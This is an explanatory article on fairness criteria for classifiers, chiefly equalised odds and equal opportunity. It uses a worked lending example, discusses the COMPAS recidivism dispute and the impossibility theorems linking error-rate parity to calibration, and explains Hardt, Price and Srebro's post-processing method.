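# Equal opportunity and equalised odds in classification, and the moral choice between them

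## Classification decisions, their two kinds of error, and three families of fairness criteria

Equalised odds and equal opportunity are two criteria for judging whether a classifier treats social groups, such as races or sexes, fairly. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes by predicting a fact nobody can observe yet, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. It can make two kinds of error, denying a loan to someone who would have repaid it or granting one to someone who will default. Equalised odds requires each kind of error to occur at the same rate in every group. Equal opportunity requires this only for the first kind. The computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro named both criteria in 2016. Choosing between them requires a view about who deserves the loan, which cannot be derived from statistics.

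Many institutions now decide this way. The Stanford MSE 125 course chapter *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* lists résumé screening, credit scoring, flagging people for welfare-fraud investigations, and the algorithm that set British A-level grades in 2020 after the exams were cancelled. The hidden fact may be a future event, such as default, or something that has already happened but has not been observed, such as fraud.

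### From a score to a decision

In what follows, Y is the outcome the lender is trying to predict, with Y=1 if the applicant would repay. D is the lender's decision, with D=1 if the lender grants the loan. G is the applicant's group.

A lender usually bases its decision on a score. A model turns the applicant's income, credit history and whatever else the lender knows into a number, often an estimate of the probability that Y=1, and the lender approves everyone above a chosen cut-off. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and machine learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, bases the cut-off on the costs of the two errors. If both errors cost the same, the best cut-off is a probability of one half. In lending it is higher, because a default loses far more than a repaid loan earns. If it loses six times as much, the chapter's illustrative ratio, a loan to someone who repays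 with probability p is worth making only if p exceeds 6(1−p), which means a probability above 6/7, or about 86%.

A higher cut-off rejects more defaulters but also more repayers. Each cut-off gives one pair of error rates, and the curve through all these pairs is the score's ROC curve. Only a score that completely separates repayers from defaulters avoids this trade-off. A score can also be crude, like the body mass index. A doctor who treats any value over 30 as a sign of diabetes risk is using a classifier. The index tends to be too high for tall people, so its errors correlate with height, which has nothing to do with the disease.

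### The confusion table

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from group a, of whom 800 would repay, and 1,000 from group b, of whom 500 would. The lender's rule produces the following decisions.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 640 | 300 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 160 | 200 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 60 | 50 |
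| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 140 | 450 |

This is a confusion table with one column per group. The example stipulates the counts for refused applicants, because a real lender would not find out whether they would have repaid. Every rate that matters here is a ratio of these counts.

| Rate | Calculation | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | repayers ÷ all applicants | 0.80 | 0.50 |
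| Approval rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False negative rate | refused repayers ÷ all repayers | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| True negative rate | refused defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 0.91 | 0.86 |
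| Negative predictive value | refused defaulters ÷ all refused | 0.47 | 0.69 |

Overall accuracy is nearly the same in both groups, 78% in a and 75% in b, which is one reason to look past it.

TPR and FPR are calculated among people who would have the same outcome, while the predictive values are calculated among people who received the same decision. The two denominators are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of the people *predicted* to have the trait, which is really one minus the positive predictive value. On the lender's figures, this mistake would reverse the comparison, because group a has the higher FPR (60 of 200 defaulters, against 50 of 500) but the lower share of mistaken loans among approvals (60 of 700, against 50 of 350).

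### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Leaving the group out of a model's inputs does not remove all information about it, because other inputs can carry the same information. In a segregated city, for example, a postcode is a good clue to race. A Stanford MSE 125 simulation gave each of 5,000 people a group label, an underlying ability to repay and a postcode-like proxy for both. A model that used all three produced average predictions for the two groups that were 10.5 percentage points apart. A model that used only the proxy produced a gap of 14.7 points. The second model also lacked the ability variable, so the wider gap can't be attributed entirely to the missing group label. Still, a model with no group label produced a large difference between the groups, so checking for fairness requires looking at the decisions themselves.

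Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do that, and *Classification* argues that nearly all of them reduce to three. The same criterion can have four or five names, and Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" across the field.

**Independence** requires the decision to be statistically independent of group, so that approval rates are equal:

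$P(D=1 \mid G=a) = P(D=1 \mid G=b)$

Independence is also called demographic parity or statistical parity. Its defenders sometimes start from the idea that all groups have an equal claim to the good in question. The lender approves 70% of group a and 35% of group b, so its rule falls far short of independence. To comply while still making 1,050 loans, it would have to make 525 in each group. But group b contains only 500 repayers, so even a lender with perfect foresight would have to lend to 25 people certain to default, while refusing 275 applicants in group a who would repay. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) state in *Fairness Metrics* that independence rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. Independence also doesn't guard against carelessness. A company could hire from two groups at the same rate, choosing from one after diligent interviews and from the other almost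 at random, and then point to the second group's poor results.

**Separation** applies the same test among people who share an outcome:

$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=b)$, for $y=1$ and for $y=0$

With y=1 this is equality of TPR, and with y=0 it is equality of FPR. The idea is that the strength of a person's claim depends on their outcome. If more of group a would repay, a lender may approve more of group a, but two people who would both repay should have the same chance. In the example, repayers get a loan 80% of the time in group a and 60% in group b, while defaulters get one 30% and 10% of the time. Applicants from group a are therefore 20 percentage points more likely to get a loan, whether they would repay or default. If the lender left group a's approvals unchanged, it would have to approve 100 more repayers and 100 more defaulters in group b to comply. It could instead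 cut group a's approvals to 480 repayers and 20 defaulters, or bring both groups to some other common pair of rates.

**Sufficiency** turns the condition round. Once the decision is fixed, group should add nothing to what one can infer about the outcome:

$P(Y=1 \mid D=d, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid D=d, G=b)$, for $d=1$ and for $d=0$

For a yes-or-no decision this means equal positive and equal negative predictive values. (Some writers use "predictive parity" for equality of both values, others for equality of the positive value alone.) The lender's positive predictive values are fairly close, since 91% of approved applicants in group a and 86% in group b repay. Among refused applicants, 53% of group a would have repaid but only 31% of group b. Equalising one value can widen the gap in the other. If the lender approved 28 defaulters in group b instead of 50, the positive predictive values would match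 almost exactly, but the gap between the negative ones would grow from 22 to 23 percentage points.

Calibration within groups is closely related to sufficiency but applies to scores. It requires that a score of 0.7 mean a 70% chance of repayment for members of either group. Ordinary training often achieves this unintentionally. In the textbook's example, an off-the-shelf model trained to predict income from US census data produced scores that were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups. A regulator who demanded calibration might therefore change very little. Calibration also tends to be lost when a cut-off turns scores into yes-or-no decisions, so a lender can have well-calibrated scores and still fail sufficiency in its decisions.

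Garg and colleagues show how the three families hang together. The share of a group that would repay *and* gets a loan can be computed in two ways:

positive predictive value × approval rate = TPR × base rate

For group a, 0.914 × 0.70 and 0.80 × 0.80 both give 0.64. For group b, 0.857 × 0.35 and 0.60 × 0.50 both give 0.30. Sufficiency concerns the first factor, independence the second and separation the third. The fourth, the base rate, is a fact about the applicants that the lender doesn't control. When base rates differ between groups, equalising one factor makes it harder to equalise the others. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no useful but imperfect score can then satisfy any two of the families.

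All three families of criteria depend only on the eight counts in the confusion table. This makes them easy to check, but they can't be used to identify the cause of a disparity. The same eight counts could come from a prejudiced loan officer or from a labour market that pays group b less.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the choice of fairness criterion became the subject of a public dispute over COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014. It treated a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) had a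 higher-risk score. The opposite error was more common for white defendants, with 48% of white reoffenders having a low score, compared with 28% of black reoffenders. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* presented this as racial bias. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, later renamed equivant, rejected that conclusion "unequivocally" in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that the score predicted equally well for both races. The tables in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* largely support this, since 63% of black and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk score were arrested again. Northpointe attributed the unequal error rates to the groups' different distributions of scores. ProPublica conceded that more black defendants would be expected in the higher-risk category, given rearrest rates of 51% for black and 39% for white defendants, but called this "not the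 whole story". It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. Northpointe also objected to the cut-off. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that a stricter cut-off made the disparity worse, because black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to score 8 or above.

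Both sides calculated correctly, but ProPublica measured separation and Northpointe measured something close to sufficiency. "Positive" also has a different meaning here. In the lending example, a false positive benefits a borrower who defaults, whereas in the COMPAS figures it is a higher-risk label on someone who would not have reoffended.

Smola and Smola recount that researchers on educational and employment tests had already proposed rival definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s and shown that they conflict. COMPAS brought the disagreement to a wider audience. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, recalls that academics argued at length over whether unequal error rates matter at all, while to the public the disparities "seemed to speak for themselves". Narayanan thinks the disparities do matter, but only as a sign that something may be wrong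 with the wider system of decisions, and that equal error rates should never be imposed on an algorithm as a constraint.

ProPublica alleged a disparity in each kind of error, and the statistics don't establish that the two disparities are equally serious. The lender's figures raise the same problem. A repayer from group b is twice as likely to be refused as a repayer from group a, and the complaint is easy to understand because this person would have paid the money back. A defaulter from group b can also point to a disparity, since defaulters in group a are three times as likely to get a loan. Is that also an injustice, when neither would have repaid? Must a fair rule equalise both error rates, or is one enough, and on what grounds should we decide?

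## How equalised odds, equal opportunity and separation are related

Group b's repayers and defaulters each have a complaint against the lender. The repayers' complaint corresponds to the separation equation with y=1, known as TPR parity, and the defaulters' complaint corresponds to the equation with y=0, known as FPR parity.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) gave the name "equal opportunity" to TPR parity with no condition on defaulters. They defined equalised odds as the decision being independent of group once the outcome is fixed, which is also the definition of separation.

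For a yes-or-no decision, separation is equivalent to TPR parity and FPR parity together. Separation requires the decision to have the same probability distribution in both groups among repayers, and also among defaulters. When the lender can only approve or refuse, the probability of approval determines the whole distribution, so matching it among repayers is TPR parity and matching it among defaulters is FPR parity. If the lender could offer a small loan, a large loan or none, it would have to match two probabilities among repayers and two among defaulters.

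Some writing uses these terms more loosely. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), for example, lists both equalised odds and equal opportunity under separation, although equal opportunity requires only one of separation's two conditions.

### Four rules for the lender

Suppose that lowering the cut-off for group b moves it along a ROC curve from its original rates (FPR 0.1, TPR 0.6) through (0.3, 0.7) to (0.5, 0.8). The lender could then adopt any of these rules:

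| Rule | Group a: TPR / FPR | Repayers approved (of 800) | Defaulters approved (of 200) | Group b: TPR / FPR | Repayers approved (of 500) | Defaulters approved (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 / 0.3 | 640 | 60 | 0.6 / 0.1 | 300 | 50 |
| TPR parity | 0.8 / 0.3 | 640 | 60 | 0.8 / 0.5 | 400 | 250 |
| FPR parity | 0.8 / 0.3 | 640 | 60 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 350 | 150 |
| Equalised odds | 0.7 / 0.3 | 560 | 60 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 350 | 150 |

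Equalised odds requires both TPR parity and FPR parity, and neither implies the other. Under TPR parity, repayers have the same chance of a loan in both groups, but defaulters get one 50% of the time in group b and 30% in group a. The original rule favoured group a's defaulters, so the gap has reversed. Under FPR parity, defaulters have the same chance of a loan in both groups, but the rate for repayers is still 10 percentage points lower in group b than in group a.

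Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same TPR and FPR. A TPR of 0.7 with an FPR of 0.3 lies on group b's curve but below group a's, because the lender can approve 80% of group a's repayers at the same FPR. To bring group a down to 70%, the lender deliberately ignores some of what it knows about that group. Compared with FPR parity, this refuses 80 more repayers in group a and changes nothing in group b.

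Approving everyone satisfies equalised odds, because the true and false positive rates are then 1 for every group. Approving no one also satisfies it, with both rates at 0. So does a perfect predictor, which Hardt and colleagues stressed when they preferred their criterion to equal approval rates.

### Swapping the labels

Nothing in the mathematics determines which outcome to code as Y=1. The lender could predict default instead of repayment, with Y′ = 1−Y, and record refusals instead of approvals, with D′ = 1−D. The true positive rate then becomes

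$P(D'=1 \mid Y'=1, G) = P(D=0 \mid Y=0, G) = 1 - \mathrm{FPR}$

where FPR is the rate in the old coding. TPR parity in the new coding is therefore FPR parity in the old one, although not a single loan has changed. Equalised odds is the same constraint in both, since the swap only exchanges its halves.

Hardt and colleagues gave "equal opportunity" a meaning as well as a formula by taking Y=1 to be the "advantaged" outcome, such as not defaulting on a loan, although slightly earlier they give "default on loan" as an example of an outcome. If an author codes the data the other way, the formula no longer matches the meaning. *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) codes Y=1 as reoffending and uses "equality of opportunity" for equal false positive rates. This keeps the meaning, because people who do not reoffend have the advantaged outcome,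 but the formula now conditions on Y=0 instead of Y=1. A reader comparing two papers has to check the coding before assuming that they equalise the same thing. Deciding which outcome counts as advantaged is a moral judgement, which the coding only records.

### Dropping a condition and tolerating a gap

Equal opportunity weakens equalised odds by dropping the requirement that FPRs be equal, so it permits any gap in FPR. Another way to weaken equalised odds is to keep both requirements but allow a small gap in each. McNamara's version lets each group's TPR differ from the overall TPR by up to a fixed proportion, and does the same for FPR. Similarly, under the "80% rule" in American discrimination law, one group's approval rate should be at least four-fifths of the other's.

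These relaxations can disagree about the lender. If a regulator applied a four-fifths test to TPR and FPR, the lender would pass on FPR, since 0.7 is 88% of 0.8, but fail on TPR, since 0.3 is 60% of 0.5. A rule that put group b between two of the points on its curve, at a TPR of 0.68 and an FPR of 0.26, would pass both tests without satisfying either equation.

The result of a ratio test also depends on whether approval or refusal is coded as the positive outcome, whereas the result of a test for exact equality does not. The FPR parity rule approves group b's repayers at 88% of the rate for group a's, but refuses them at one and a half times the rate (30% against 20%). These decisions therefore pass a four-fifths test on approvals but fail it on refusals.

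### Separation of a score

Separation can also apply to the score behind the decision, which is a much stronger requirement. The distribution of scores among repayers must be the same in both groups, and so must the distribution among defaulters. Hardt and colleagues point out that any cut-off applied to such a score gives a decision with equalised odds. Conversely, equal error rates at every cut-off are enough for separation, but Smola and Smola prove that no finite set of cut-offs is enough if the score can take infinitely many values.

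A worked example in *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) illustrates the difference with two groups of 50 people. In one group, 42 people score 0.95, and 40 of them are positive cases. In the other, 18 people score 0.56, and 10 of them are positive. Everyone else scores 0 and is negative. With a cut-off of 0.5, the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 20% in both groups, so the decision satisfies equalised odds. If the cut-off is raised to 0.6, nobody in the second group is approved, while the first group's rates stay the same.

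If a score satisfies separation, the two groups also have the same ROC curve and reach each point on it at the same cut-off. The lender's score does not satisfy separation, because at an FPR of 0.3 it finds 80% of group a's repayers and 70% of group b's. To achieve equalised odds in the table, the lender has to treat applicants with the same score differently depending on their group.

Writers use the name "equalised odds" for at least three conditions on a score, which Nielsen and Stewart (2024) distinguish in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*. The strong version is separation of the score. The threshold version requires equal error rates at one specified cut-off. The average version requires repayers to have the same average score in both groups, and defaulters to do so too. The strong version implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose two repayers in one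 group score 1/3 and 2/3, and the only repayer in the other scores 1/2. The averages match, but a cut-off of 0.4 rejects half of the first group's repayers and none of the second's. Nielsen and Stewart also found published accounts that state a well-known impossibility theorem for the wrong version.

### Equalised odds and approval rates

Equalised odds limits how far approval rates can differ. A group's approval rate is FPR + p(TPR − FPR), where p is its base rate. If both groups share the same TPR and FPR, subtracting gives McNamara's result:

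gap in approval rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates

For the lender this is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 percentage points, which matches the approval rates of 62% and 50% in the table. When an imperfect but informative decision satisfies equalised odds, the approval gap is always narrower than the gap in base rates. The approval gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR, and in the second case the decision carries no information about the outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) reaches the same conclusion. In its mortgage example, a bank satisfies both statistical parity and equalised odds, despite base rates of 10% and 33%, by preselecting 30% of good and bad risks alike.

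Without equalised odds, the approval gap can be split into parts due to the TPR gap, the FPR gap and the base rates, using a formula that Rivas and Frank (2026) derive in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*. On the lender's original figures, these parts are 16, 4 and 15 points of the 35-point gap. Because the parts can cancel, groups with equal approval rates can still have different TPRs, and narrowing the approval gap can reverse the TPR gap. Rivas and Frank trained a small neural network to predict who earned more than $50,000, and constrained the difference between its average predictions for men and women. This cut the approval gap from 18.3 to 10.0 points, but the TPR for men went from 8.7 points higher than for women to 8.7 points lower. These figures are averages of three runs that varied by about 5 points, so the exact symmetry is a coincidence, but the reversal appeared on average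 in every model and test condition they tried.

### Why unequal base rates set equalised odds against sufficiency

The conflict with sufficiency takes a little more algebra. In a group of N applicants, the lender approves TPR × pN repayers and FPR × (1−p)N defaulters. Among approved applicants, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is (1−PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. So

$\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} = \frac{\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-p)}{\mathrm{TPR}\,p}$

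and rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain the COMPAS dispute:

$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \times \mathrm{TPR}$

This formula follows from the definitions of the rates, so it holds for any decision, human or automated. The factor p/(1−p) is 4 in group a and 1 in group b. If the two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, group a's FPR must be four times group b's. All three can match only if the base rates do, or in the degenerate cases where the decision produces no false positives or no true positives. Sufficiency also requires equal negative predictive values, which leaves decisions that are always right or always wrong as the only exceptions.

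The identity splits the COMPAS disparity in FPR into three factors. Because black defendants had the higher rearrest rate, the base-rate factor is about 1.6 times as large for them. Their TPR was about 1.4 times as high, which widened the FPR gap, and their slightly higher PPV narrowed it by a factor of 0.85. The product of these factors is the FPR ratio of 1.9 that ProPublica reported. Given similar predictive values, unequal base rates made some imbalance unavoidable, but they did not determine its size or how it was divided between the two error rates.

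TPR parity alone can coexist with equal PPV, because FPR can differ between the groups to offset the difference in base rates. The lender could keep its original rule for group b, with a TPR of 0.6 and a PPV of 86%, and approve 480 repayers and 80 defaulters in group a, which gives the same TPR and PPV. But it would then refuse 160 more of group a's repayers and accept 20 more of its defaulters than before, and the FPR gap would grow from 20 points to 30. With this score, the lender could not instead raise group b to group a's original TPR and PPV, because that would require an FPR of 0.075 at a TPR of 0.8, where the FPR on group b's curve is 0.5.

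### Calibrated scores

Chouldechova's argument concerns decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores. Their "balance" for the positive and negative classes is the average version of equalised odds. A score can have this balance and be calibrated within each group only if the available information predicts every outcome with certainty or the base rates are equal.

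Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short geometric proof. Let x be the average score of a group's defaulters, and let y be the amount by which its repayers' average score falls short of 1. These are the score's versions of the false positive and false negative rates. The average of a calibrated score equals the base rate, so

$p(1-y) + (1-p)x = p$, and therefore $y = \frac{1-p}{p}\,x$

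For each group this is a straight line through the origin. In the lender's case the line is y = x/4 for group a and y = x for group b. Balance requires both groups to be at the same point, but the lines meet only at the origin, where the score is perfect.

Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even satisfying the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, and Smola and Smola have since given a simple bound. Suppose the lender's score is calibrated, and the groups' average scores differ by at most 0.03, both among repayers and among defaulters. Since the base rates differ by 0.3, the score's average distance from the true outcome can be at most 0.03/0.3, or 0.1, which very few predictions of human behaviour achieve.

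Could weakening calibration avoid the conflict? The natural candidate is sufficiency, which requires a score to mean the same in both groups but not to equal the actual probability. Smola and Smola's proof covers it. Replace each score by the share of people with that score who repay. The new score is calibrated, so its average in each group is the base rate. Under separation, its average among repayers is the same in both groups, and so is its average among defaulters. The groups' overall averages can then differ only because the groups contain different shares of repayers, which gives

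gap in base rates = gap in base rates × (repayers' average − defaulters' average)

If the base rates differ, the bracket must equal 1, so every repayer has a new score of 1 and every defaulter has a new score of 0. The original score can still look imperfect. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, every positive case scores 4/5 and every negative case scores 3/4. This satisfies both separation and sufficiency, and anyone who knew the rule could tell the outcome from the score.

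Base rate tracking, which the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed in 2022, weakens calibration in a different way. It requires only that the difference between the average score and the base rate be the same in each group. Average scores of 0.9 in group a and 0.6 in group b would meet this requirement if the base rates were 0.8 and 0.5, since both scores would be 0.1 too high. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that this condition is also generally incompatible with equalised odds. In the notation above, a group's average score minus its base rate is x − p(x + y). If x and y are the same in both groups, this difference can be the same only when the base rates are equal or x + y is 0. Comparing ratios instead of differences leads to the same result.

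Nielsen and Stewart found a condition, which they call spanning, that is compatible with equalised odds. It requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. This is easy to satisfy, since a yes-or-no decision does so as long as it approves someone and refuses someone in each group. Nielsen and Stewart accept that spanning is weak on its own and propose it only as one requirement among several.

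A more practical way out, which Stewart and colleagues credit to Reich and Vijaykumar, is to calibrate the score but equalise the error rates of the decision based on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a common cut-off of 0.5, the FPRs are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.3 raises its FPR to 26.9% and brings its false negative rate to 26.6%, close to the first group's 28.2%. Chouldechova's identity still applies to the resulting decisions, however, so the second group's PPV falls from 69% to about 54%, while the first group's stays at 73%.

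### Calibration with one error rate equalised

Pleiss and colleagues show that a score that must stay calibrated can keep part of equalised odds, in the form of one condition such as equal false-positive rates, equal false-negative rates or an equal weighted sum of the two. If neither group's score can be made more accurate, the only way to meet that condition is to reduce the accuracy of the better one. Their procedure randomly selects a fraction of the group with the lower error and replaces those people's scores with the group's base rate. This preserves calibration and raises the group's error until it matches the other group's.

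Suppose the lender wants y to be equal across the groups, which is the counterpart of equal opportunity for scores. Group a's repayers average 0.9 and group b's average 0.85, so y is 0.1 for group a and 0.15 for group b. Giving everyone in group a the base rate of 0.8 would raise its y to 0.2. To raise it to 0.15, the lender replaces a randomly chosen half of group a's scores with 0.8. This also raises the average score of group a's defaulters from 0.4 to 0.6. Group b's defaulters still average 0.15, so the gap between the two groups' defaulters widens from 0.25 to 0.45. If group b's y had been above 0.2, the lender couldn't have matched it by withholding group a's scores, because 0.2 is the highest y a calibrated score can have in group a.

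Pleiss and colleagues state that equalising one error rate necessarily increases the disparity in the other, but this does not follow from their own geometry. If y were 0.18 in group a and 0.1 in group b, the lender would withhold information from group b instead, and the gap between defaulters' average scores would shrink from 0.62 to 0.54. The gap widens when the group with the higher base rate loses information.

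In the income prediction experiment, equalising y between men and women was feasible but widened the gap in x. The heart disease experiment equalised a weighted cost between two age groups, counting a false negative three times as much as a false positive. The groups started out with nearly equal costs, so little had to change. On COMPAS, equalising x between black and white defendants was impossible because white defendants' scores would have had to be less informative than simply assigning each of them the base rate for white defendants.

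Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that discarding information at random is hard to defend to the person whose score it removes. They prove that no solution with lower error exists without better scores, so one option is to collect more information. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) does this by fixing the average amount of information a decision-maker may gather per person and letting the amount differ between groups. For the same overall budget, this method achieved calibration and equal opportunity with substantially fewer false positives and false negatives in both groups than random withholding did.

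## Hardt, Price and Srebro's method and what each constraint costs

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues defined equalised odds and equal opportunity, and showed how to adjust an existing classifier's decisions to meet either definition without retraining it. Researchers call this post-processing, and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes it as a standard tool for equalising error rates. Pleiss and colleagues build on this technique when they replace some people's scores at random.

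Hardt and colleagues wanted an alternative to demographic parity, which lets a lender choose carelessly within one group and rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and coauthors had raised both objections in 2012. Hardt and colleagues add that a lender may choose carelessly without intending to if it has little data on one group. Dwork and coauthors proposed treating similar people similarly, but a suitable measure of similarity between applicants is hard to find. Hardt and colleagues use the outcome instead, so two applicants are comparable if both would repay.

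### Adjusting yes-or-no decisions

The adjusted decision may depend only on the original score or decision, the applicant's group and a random draw. Hardt and colleagues call such a rule a derived predictor. To design one, the lender must know how often each combination of score, group and outcome occurs, but does not need anyone's income or credit history.

Suppose the lender has kept only its yes-or-no decisions. A derived rule then consists of four probabilities, the chance of a loan for people it originally approved and for people it originally refused, in each group. On a graph with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, keeping the original decisions for group a gives the point (0.3, 0.8) and reversing them all gives (0.7, 0.2). Refusing everyone gives (0, 0) and approving everyone gives (1, 1). By mixing these four rules at random, the lender can reach exactly the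 points in the parallelogram with these four corners.

Group b has its own parallelogram, with (0.1, 0.6) as the original point. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie where the parallelograms overlap. The expected loss from errors and the constraints are both linear in the four probabilities. Finding the rule with the lowest expected loss is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

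For the lender, the upper edges of the two parallelograms cross at an FPR of 1/4 and a TPR of 2/3. The lender reaches this point by randomly refusing one in six of the applicants it had approved in group a and randomly approving one in six of those it had refused in group b. Equal opportunity requires only equal TPRs. If a default loses three times what a repaid loan earns, the cheapest way to equalise them is to refuse a quarter of group a's approved applicants and leave group b's decisions unchanged. The table gives profit in units of what one repaid loan earns.

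| Rule | Group a: repayers / defaulters approved | Group b: repayers / defaulters approved | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 640 / 60 | 300 / 50 | 610 |
| Equal opportunity | 480 / 45 | 300 / 50 | 495 |
| Equalised odds | 533 / 50 | 333 / 125 | 342 |

Equal opportunity costs the lender less than equalised odds, but it gives loans to 87 fewer repayers and does nothing for anyone in group b. Equalised odds makes the decisions less informative in both groups. In each group, repayers were originally 50 percentage points more likely than defaulters to get a loan, and under equalised odds they are only 42 points more likely. If a default lost six times what a repaid loan earns, the lender would lose money under this rule, and the best derived rule that satisfies equalised odds would be to lend to nobody.

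### Adjusting a score

A lender that still has its scores can do better, because a score carries more information than a yes or no, but it will usually need a different cut-off for each group. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, assumes that a given score indicates the same chance of the outcome in both groups, that a higher score always indicates a higher chance, and that the higher the score, the more common it is in one group relative to the other. Any shared cut-off that approves some people and refuses others then gives the group with the higher base rate a higher TPR and FPR. With the lender's base rates of 0.8 and 0.5, either the false negative rate would be at least 1.6 times as high in group b, or the FPR would be at least 2.5 times as high in group a. Camp found that the COMPAS scores of black and white defendants approximately fit these conditions.

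If the lender chooses at random between two cut-offs, a group's rates fall on the straight line between the two corresponding points on its ROC curve. Randomising therefore lets the lender reach any point between the curve and the diagonal line where TPR equals FPR. Equalised odds requires all groups to have the same TPR and FPR, so their shared point must lie within every group's region. The highest TPR available at each FPR is therefore set by whichever group's curve is lowest there.

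At an FPR of 0.3, group b has the lowest curve, with a TPR of 0.7. Group b can reach this point with a fixed cut-off, but group a's curve passes above it, at 0.8, so no single cut-off in group a reaches it. Suppose a strict cut-off in group a approves 45% of repayers and 5% of defaulters, while a lenient one approves 95% and 55%. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss approves 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters. Applicants who pass the strict cut-off always get a loan, and those who fail the lenient one never do. The coin toss decides for everyone in between, which is 400 repayers and 100 defaulters, half of the group. Other pairs of cut-offs can reach the same point while leaving a different number of people to chance.

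Equal opportunity requires only that the groups be at the same height on the graph, so each group can stay on its own curve, with one fixed cut-off and no lottery. The total cost is a bowl-shaped function of the common TPR, so the lender can find the minimum by comparing the costs at two trial values, discarding the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeating. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) gives a formula for the best cut-off when both errors cost the same. The cut-off is a probability of one half plus a correction that depends on the group.

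There is an exception when many people share a score, because a cut-off cannot separate them. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) explains that the best rule may then need a lottery among the people exactly at the cut-off. This could easily happen with COMPAS, which has only ten possible scores. A yes-or-no decision is the extreme case, which is why the lender with no scores had to choose at random even for equal opportunity.

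### Why adjusting afterwards can be enough

Hardt and colleagues prove that training a classifier without regard for fairness and correcting it later can work as well as any other way of meeting the same constraint, provided the score is ideal. An ideal score equals the true probability of repayment given everything the lender knows. With such a score, the best possible classifier with equalised odds is a derived predictor, and the same holds for equal opportunity.

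To see why, suppose a classifier satisfies equalised odds and uses every detail in the application. We can build a new rule from it. When someone from group a with a score of 0.7 applies, the new rule picks another member of group a with the same score at random, and gives the applicant the decision that the original classifier would make for that person. The ideal score already contains everything the details reveal about repayment, so the new rule has the same error rates and expected cost as the original. But it uses only score, group and chance, so it is a derived predictor. The same argument works for any criterion that depends only on the decision, the outcome and the group.

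Hardt and colleagues also bound how much using an imperfect score instead of the ideal one can add to the average loss. The bound depends on d, the largest difference, over all cut-offs, groups and outcomes, between the share of people above the cut-off under the actual score and the share under the ideal score. If no mistake has a loss greater than 1, the average loss of the best derived rule is at most 2√2 × d higher than that of the best possible rule under the same constraint. A d of 0.01 would therefore add less than 0.03 to the average loss per person.

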